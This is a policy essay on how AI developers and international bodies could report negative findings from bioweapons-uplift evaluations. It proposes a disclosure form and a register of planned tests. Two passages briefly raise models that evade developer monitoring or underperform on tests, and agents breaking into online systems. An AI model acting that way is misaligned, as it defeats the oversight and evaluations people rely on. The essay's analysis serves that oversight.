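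METR argues that evaluators see more when companies can share secrets safely, and that it is reasonable for a company to check a report for them. This is a fair defence of review, but review does not require a power to block conclusions. Readers would never know about a report that a company had blocked. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug. A developer could remove much of the suspicion that it had blocked a report by naming its evaluators when testing begins and agreeing that each may publish its overall conclusion, with only supporting details open to redaction. People would then ask questions if a named evaluator published nothing.

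Critics also point to short testing windows. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, during which three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking with the model. That was enough time to run a set of existing benchmarks. But a short window weakens a negative finding more than a positive one, because an evaluator that has seen nothing dangerous by the eighth day may simply have run out of time.

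Developers can partly make up for limited testing time by sharing earlier versions of a model during training, so that evaluators can prepare their methods before the final version arrives. Reviews of documents can also continue after release, as METR's did, provided the developer can still restrict the model if the review finds problems. More time does not settle every question, however. METR says that a conventional test before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An evaluator with access only to the model should therefore not vouch for a claim that the model was doing its best.

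## Minimum disclosure under an international regime

The European Union, California and New York each set reporting rules, but none covers every developer whose models an attacker could use. An international regime could set one minimum for all developers. Governments have not agreed on a minimum for reporting tests of weapons uplift, but they have published advice and opened talks, and they have decades of experience with reporting under arms-control treaties.

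### Advice, talks and proposals

The international network of government AI institutes has come closest to a common reporting standard. In its post for the network, ISED proposes that evaluators disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The kind of use matters for weapons findings because a test that gives the model one try at each question is poor evidence about an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times. ISED also wants a confidence interval for almost every score. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

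A developer could meet ISED's minimum and still choose its threshold after seeing the score, because the minimum includes neither a threshold nor a decision rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice in its guide to automated tests, meaning that researchers write, review and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. It does not ask them to file any of this with an outsider.

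The International Network of AI Safety Institutes cannot compel anyone to report. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that they have since committed to focus on the science of measurement, with the UK as coordinator. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member, so even a binding network standard would not cover Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai in China.

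In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The passages from both governments' announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention weapons tests. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely reason for a notification would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems. He adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. A channel of this kind is for emergencies, so neither government would have a reason to use it to report that a model gives no weapons uplift.

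The November talks came closer to the subject. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The most specific result, described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concerns human control of major military operations. However, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist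 regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. An exchange of testing practices therefore looks like a more realistic start than a treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans these weapons, could also include a minimum disclosure requirement. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that efforts to strengthen the convention must cover AI-enabled risks. Its members are preparing for a 2027 review conference, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transparency, verification and new science among the seven areas under negotiation. After the August session, negotiators had five working days left to finish their recommendations. They are unlikely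 to add a new kind of report in that time, but they made progress on a proposed science and technology body that could consider one later.

Most published proposals concern what AI must never do, and few specify what states should disclose. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed in Beijing on a red line against AI systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. They asked governments to register models above certain thresholds, and wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Neither document specifies what evidence a developer would file to show that it had not crossed a red line.

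The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework includes a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes companies' answers. But the questions mostly concern a company's general practices, so a company can complete the questionnaire without reporting a result for any particular model. If governments agreed on a red line for weapons assistance, every developer would have to support a claim that its models don't cross it, and the wording of that claim would matter a great deal.

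### How three treaties word a negative

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, since 1987. The reports cover matters such as biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. *BWC confidence building measures*, a study of the system, explains that the reports are not legally binding and that members disagree about whether they must file them. No more than half filed in any year until 2021. CBW Events covered a 2025 meeting at which the head of the convention's support unit reported that numbers had improved, especially among states filing for the first time. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* publishes a report only if the state consents, and nobody is assigned to analyse the reports.

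The cover page lets a state tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. The reliability of the second claim depends on the state's earlier filings, just as a developer's claim that its model adds nothing to an earlier one depends on the findings for that earlier model. A state that files no report has made neither claim. An AI form should therefore have separate entries for "tested and below the threshold", "no change since the last report" and "not tested", and readers should treat a blank as "not tested".

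The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives a new member 30 days to declare whether it owns chemical weapons. Inspectors from the treaty's organisation, the OPCW, can check the answer. The OPCW has repeatedly reported that Syria's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete. It could make this judgement about the declaration without knowing exactly what Syria had left out.

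The OPCW also tests the laboratories that analyse its samples. In a proficiency test, each laboratory receives samples that may contain small amounts of relevant chemicals among many harmless ones, and has 15 days to report what it finds. It has to keep scoring well to stay on the OPCW's list. When a listed laboratory reports that it detected no nerve agent in a sample, readers know that it has found such chemicals in past tests.

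AI testers have no equivalent of the OPCW's laboratory tests, but an organiser could create one by training some copies of a model in a rare, harmless laboratory skill, leaving other copies alone, and sending them all to each testing team without revealing which were which. If a team missed the added skill, readers would have good reason to discount its negative findings. The OPCW fails a laboratory that reports a chemical that was not there. Scoring for AI testers should not copy this rule, because although a false accusation against a state is a grave error, the graver error in a no-uplift finding is to miss a real ability. One weakness of the test is that a skill added by training may be easier to find than one the model picked up by itself.

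The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has the most useful wording. In its yearly statement, the strength of each conclusion depends on how much its inspectors could see. The table gives the main grades of conclusion and a possible equivalent for AI models.

| What the IAEA could check | What it concludes | Possible equivalent for an AI model |
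|---|---|---|
| Declared material, and signs of undeclared material or activities, with the evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Uplift was below the threshold in every test, and an outside body found no sign of unreported tests |
| Declared material, with the evaluation of undeclared activities unfinished | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Uplift was below the threshold in the tests the developer reported |
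| Only particular items or facilities | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | Uplift was below the threshold in one test of one threat |
| Nothing, because the required agreement is not in force | No conclusion | No finding |

The IAEA learned the value of this distinction in Iraq. Before 1991 its inspectors reported no diversion of the material Iraq declared, while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme at undeclared sites. Many people took the inspectors' narrow finding for a broader assurance. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency gives its broadest conclusion only to states with an Additional Protocol in force. On this scale, most published no-uplift findings would belong in the second or third row.

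The agency also sets a threshold for its negative findings. Its inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough to make a bomb. A developer that reports no uplift above a stated multiple likewise sets a threshold for its finding.

### A candidate form

The next table sets out a minimum form with nine fields, which no government or institute has adopted. The form combines items from STREAM, ISED's five minimum disclosures and the treaty lessons. A developer would file it with the AI institute in its own country whenever it released a model, and that institute would share it with its counterparts abroad. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who need to fix what testers find. The third column covers only the first two audiences, because the developer filing the form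 already has the details.

| Field | Why readers need it | Who sees it | How someone might catch a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A result for a draft may not hold for the released model | Everyone | The institute reruns some questions on the released model and compares the scores |
| Threshold | "No uplift" has no meaning without a level | Everyone | Readers compare it with the developer's safety framework and earlier forms |
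| Decision rule and date lodged | A rule written after the result can fit any result | The institute before the test, everyone afterwards | The institute keeps its own dated copy |
| Elicitation budget | A small effort can produce a low score | Everyone sees tokens, attempts and staff hours | The institute compares the entry with computer logs and reruns a sample with a larger budget |
| Scaffolds and fine-tuning | Attackers can add tools or train the model further | Everyone sees the type and the gain; the institute sees the method | A second team uses the same methods and checks the reported gain |
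| Participants and control arm | Small groups, or control participants with access to AI, can hide uplift | Everyone | The institute checks ethics approvals, attendance and payments |
| Effect with interval | Readers need the largest uplift that fits the data | Everyone, including the number of successes in each group | Anyone can recalculate the interval, and the institute can check the raw results |
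| Verdict for each threshold | A finding about novices is not a finding about experts | Everyone | Anyone can apply the lodged rule to the reported effect |
| Attesting body | Someone has to vouch for withheld details | Everyone | The body publishes its own list of the statements it has signed |

For each threshold, the developer would choose one of four verdicts: above, below, cannot tell, or not tested. Without "cannot tell", a developer would have to report an uncertain result as "above" or "below". A verdict that relies on another model, as Anthropic's does for Haiku 5.5, would name that model and refer to its form, so that readers could trace the verdict to an actual test. ISED says disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact, so a developer of a much weaker model could reasonably leave out the fields on human participants.

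Some entries are much easier to fake than others. A false date would contradict the institute's copy, and a false interval would contradict the counts beside it. Readers have only the developer's word for staff hours, so a rerun by a second team is a better check on elicitation than the reported hours.

The decision rule raises a problem between rival states, because a developer may not want a foreign institute to read its plan before a test. The developer could instead publish a hash of the plan, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the plan from it. Once the developer releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is unchanged. If the plan is very short, the developer has to add random characters before calculating the hash, or outsiders could guess likely plans until one matched.

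### Reading a completed form

Suppose a developer releases a hypothetical model, Heron 2, and announces that it "provides no meaningful uplift towards biological weapons". The completed form reads as follows.

| Field | Entry for Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Model version | Human trial: January version, with refusals trained out. Benchmark: the version released in June |
| Threshold | A: makes novices at least three times as likely to complete a laboratory sequence that stands for making a known virus. B: replaces a leading specialist in work on a novel weapon |
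| Decision rule and date lodged | Below A if the upper end of the 95% interval is under 3 and the protocol benchmark score is under 60%. Lodged on 12 January, a week before the trial began |
| Elicitation budget | 1 million tokens per question and 900 staff hours. Average score 49% at half the token limit and 51% at the full limit |
| Scaffolds and fine-tuning | Web search and a database of papers. No extra training in biology |
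| Participants and control arm | 150 novices with the model and 150 with the internet only, for eight weeks. Six of the control arm admitted using AI |
| Effect with interval | 18 successes with the model and 15 without. Ratio 1.2, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 2.29 |
| Verdict for each threshold | A: below. B: not tested |
| Attesting body | The national institute, which read all the records and reran 30 benchmark questions, but did not observe the trial |

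The announcement overstates the result, and an outside reader can correct it using the 95% interval. The trial found no significant difference (P is about 0.58), but the interval extends to 2.29, so the data are compatible with a model that more than doubles novices' success. The corrected finding is "no more than about 2.3-fold uplift", with "about" included because a 95% interval leaves a small chance that the true figure is higher.

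The reader also has to allow for the six people in the control arm who admitted using AI, assuming at worst that they all got the model's full benefit. With an observed ratio *r*, and a share *c* of the control arm using AI, the corrected ratio is:

*R* = *r*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *cr*)

Here *r* is 2.29 at the upper end and *c* is 6 ÷ 150, or 0.04, so *R* is 2.29 × 0.96 ÷ (1 − 0.0916), or about 2.4. This correction is small, but if 30 people in the control arm had used AI, the corrected upper end would have been about 3.4, above the developer's threshold.

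The finding is also limited to novices, the only participants in the trial. The developer did not test threshold B, so the word "weapons" in the announcement covers threats that nobody examined. The trial used the January version, and the limit of 2.4 may not hold if the released version is stronger. The form gives a benchmark score only for the June version, so the reader should ask for the January version's score on the same questions.

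The benchmark entry also needs a second look, because the score was still rising when the testers stopped. It gained two points when the token limit doubled and would need nine more to reach the 60% cut-off. At that pace, this would take another four and a half doublings, or about 23 times as many tokens. Nobody knows whether the pace would hold, and the two-point gain could be partly noise. Still, a well-funded attacker could afford far more than 1 million tokens per question, so the result is more reliable for attackers with small budgets.

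A fair summary of the form would be:

> In a trial, novices using the January version of Heron 2 were at most about 2.4 times as likely to complete an eight-week laboratory task as novices using only the internet. The novices had general search tools and no specialist software. The developer has not tested whether the model helps experts with novel weapons.

If the control arm's success rate of 10% is typical, then at the upper limit 240 of every 1,000 novices would succeed instead of 100. The developer decided in January that any increase under threefold was acceptable. A reader who thinks a doubling is dangerous can still reject the verdict without accusing the developer of hiding anything, because the interval does not exclude a doubling.

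### Objections to a common form

Few governments would reveal what they know about weapons to a rival, and a reporting form is unlikely to change that. A government's list of test questions could show which steps it thinks an attacker would find hardest, and its threat models could expose gaps in its own defences.

Filling in the nine fields requires very little of this knowledge, however. The entries for Heron 2 identify no pathogen, protocol or laboratory step. The IAEA similarly keeps most of what its inspectors learn about a country confidential and publishes its conclusion. A regime could also leave out models that a state keeps for its own military or intelligence services. That would leave a gap if someone stole such a model, but amateurs and small groups mostly use models that companies sell or give away, which are the models that published no-uplift findings cover.

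Deciding whose attestation a rival would believe is harder. The United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese institute's word about a Chinese model, and vice versa. Proficiency tests could help because institutes could take part without sharing secrets. Each institute would test the same set of models with planted harmless skills, and everyone could see how many of the skills it found. A good record would show that an institute was competent, though not that it was honest about its own country's models. Such an exchange would also fit the discussion of testing practices that Bessent described.

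A second objection is that companies will learn to fill in the forms without doing the work. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting may encourage gaming. A related problem is forms that nobody reads, such as the biological convention's reports. A state can tick "nothing to declare" every year, and no official is responsible for asking whether that is plausible.

Part of the remedy is that most of the nine fields call for numbers that someone else can recalculate, so a developer cannot answer them with a tick. Institutes would also have to examine some forms closely, chosen at random, but they would not need to examine many. If an institute examined one form in ten, a developer releasing about 15 models a year, which is Anthropic's recent pace, would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of at least one close examination in a year. Close examination requires staff who understand biology, statistics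 and language models, and the institutes compete with AI companies for such people.

Neither random checks nor a STREAM score would catch a badly designed test that the developer described honestly. A reader who knows the subject can see the weakness from the form, and an institute could add a short public comment, but the developer could still publish the result.

Reporting forms also become outdated. According to a United Nations transcript from August 2025, members of the biological convention last changed theirs in 2011, and then only slightly, though they have discussed the reports regularly since. The forms have gone unchanged partly because of the pace of the convention's meetings. Members have met for three days a year between 2023 and 2026 to manage its work (UNIDIR, 2026), and they decide by consensus.

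The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes, but it is still slow compared with AI development. After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the nerve agents known as Novichoks to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. Members approved the change in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the proposal. An informative AI benchmark can become saturated in that time.

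An AI regime could therefore fix the questions in the agreement and leave the tests to a technical annex. It will make sense for a long time to ask whether the developer stated a threshold, how many people took part and how large an effect fits the data, but the choice of virology benchmark will become outdated sooner. A committee of the institutes could revise the annex each year without reopening the agreement. It could number the versions as the network recommends for tests, with one number for significant changes and others for small additions and corrections, so that readers would know which forms they could compare. ISED also expects evaluators to use report templates more often, and says that the templates have to stay flexible.

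### A register of planned tests

The hardest objection is that developers can leave trials unreported. A developer could fill in every entry on a form truthfully after running two other trials that came out differently. Suppose that a model doubles novices' odds of success. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would have a 36% chance of detecting that effect, so a developer that ran three would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.36³) of getting at least one null result. It could publish only that result without making a false statement.

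Medicine had this problem with drug trials, and in 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered before enrolling the first patient. The rule worked largely because researchers needed the journals. AI developers can announce a finding without a journal, but if the finding relies on secret details, they need an attesting body to convince outsiders. Attesting bodies could refuse to attest to any test that the developer had not registered.

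A register of planned tests would work in four steps:

1. Before a test starts, the developer enters the model, the type of threat, the kind of test and the planned size, and lodges the decision rule openly or as a hash.
2. The register gives the test a number, and the public can see that the test exists.
3. Within a fixed period after the planned end date, the developer files the completed form or explains why it stopped the test.
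4. The register marks a test as overdue if the developer does neither.

Readers of the Heron 2 form could then see whether its trial was the only one. If the register listed three novice trials for the model, one reported, one abandoned and one overdue, they would know to ask about the other two before believing the reported one. The numbering would also prevent a developer from filing several sealed plans for the same test and opening only the one that suits the result, since each test would have one plan.

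A register could also list secret tests whose results nobody expects to publish. An entry could read only "novice trial, results held by the national institute". The public would then at least know how many studies had unpublished results.

Benchmark runs would be easier to leave off the register than human trials. A human trial involves recruits, staff, laboratory space and usually an ethics committee, so dozens of people would know if one was missing. An engineer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, and developers run the same benchmarks many times while training a model. Registering every run would make the useful entries hard to find. A more workable rule would require developers to register each benchmark once per model, name in advance the model version whose score will count, and report that score and the highest score from any other version.

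An institute could check this by sampling the developer's logs. The network advises testers to label each run's log as debugging, development or a final test, so an inspector could search for final tests that have no register number. A developer could still cheat by labelling a final test as debugging or running it on computers that the inspector never sees. The IAEA has the same difficulty with undeclared sites, and it gives its broadest conclusion only after looking for them. An institute that had checked only the registered tests should limit its statement to those.
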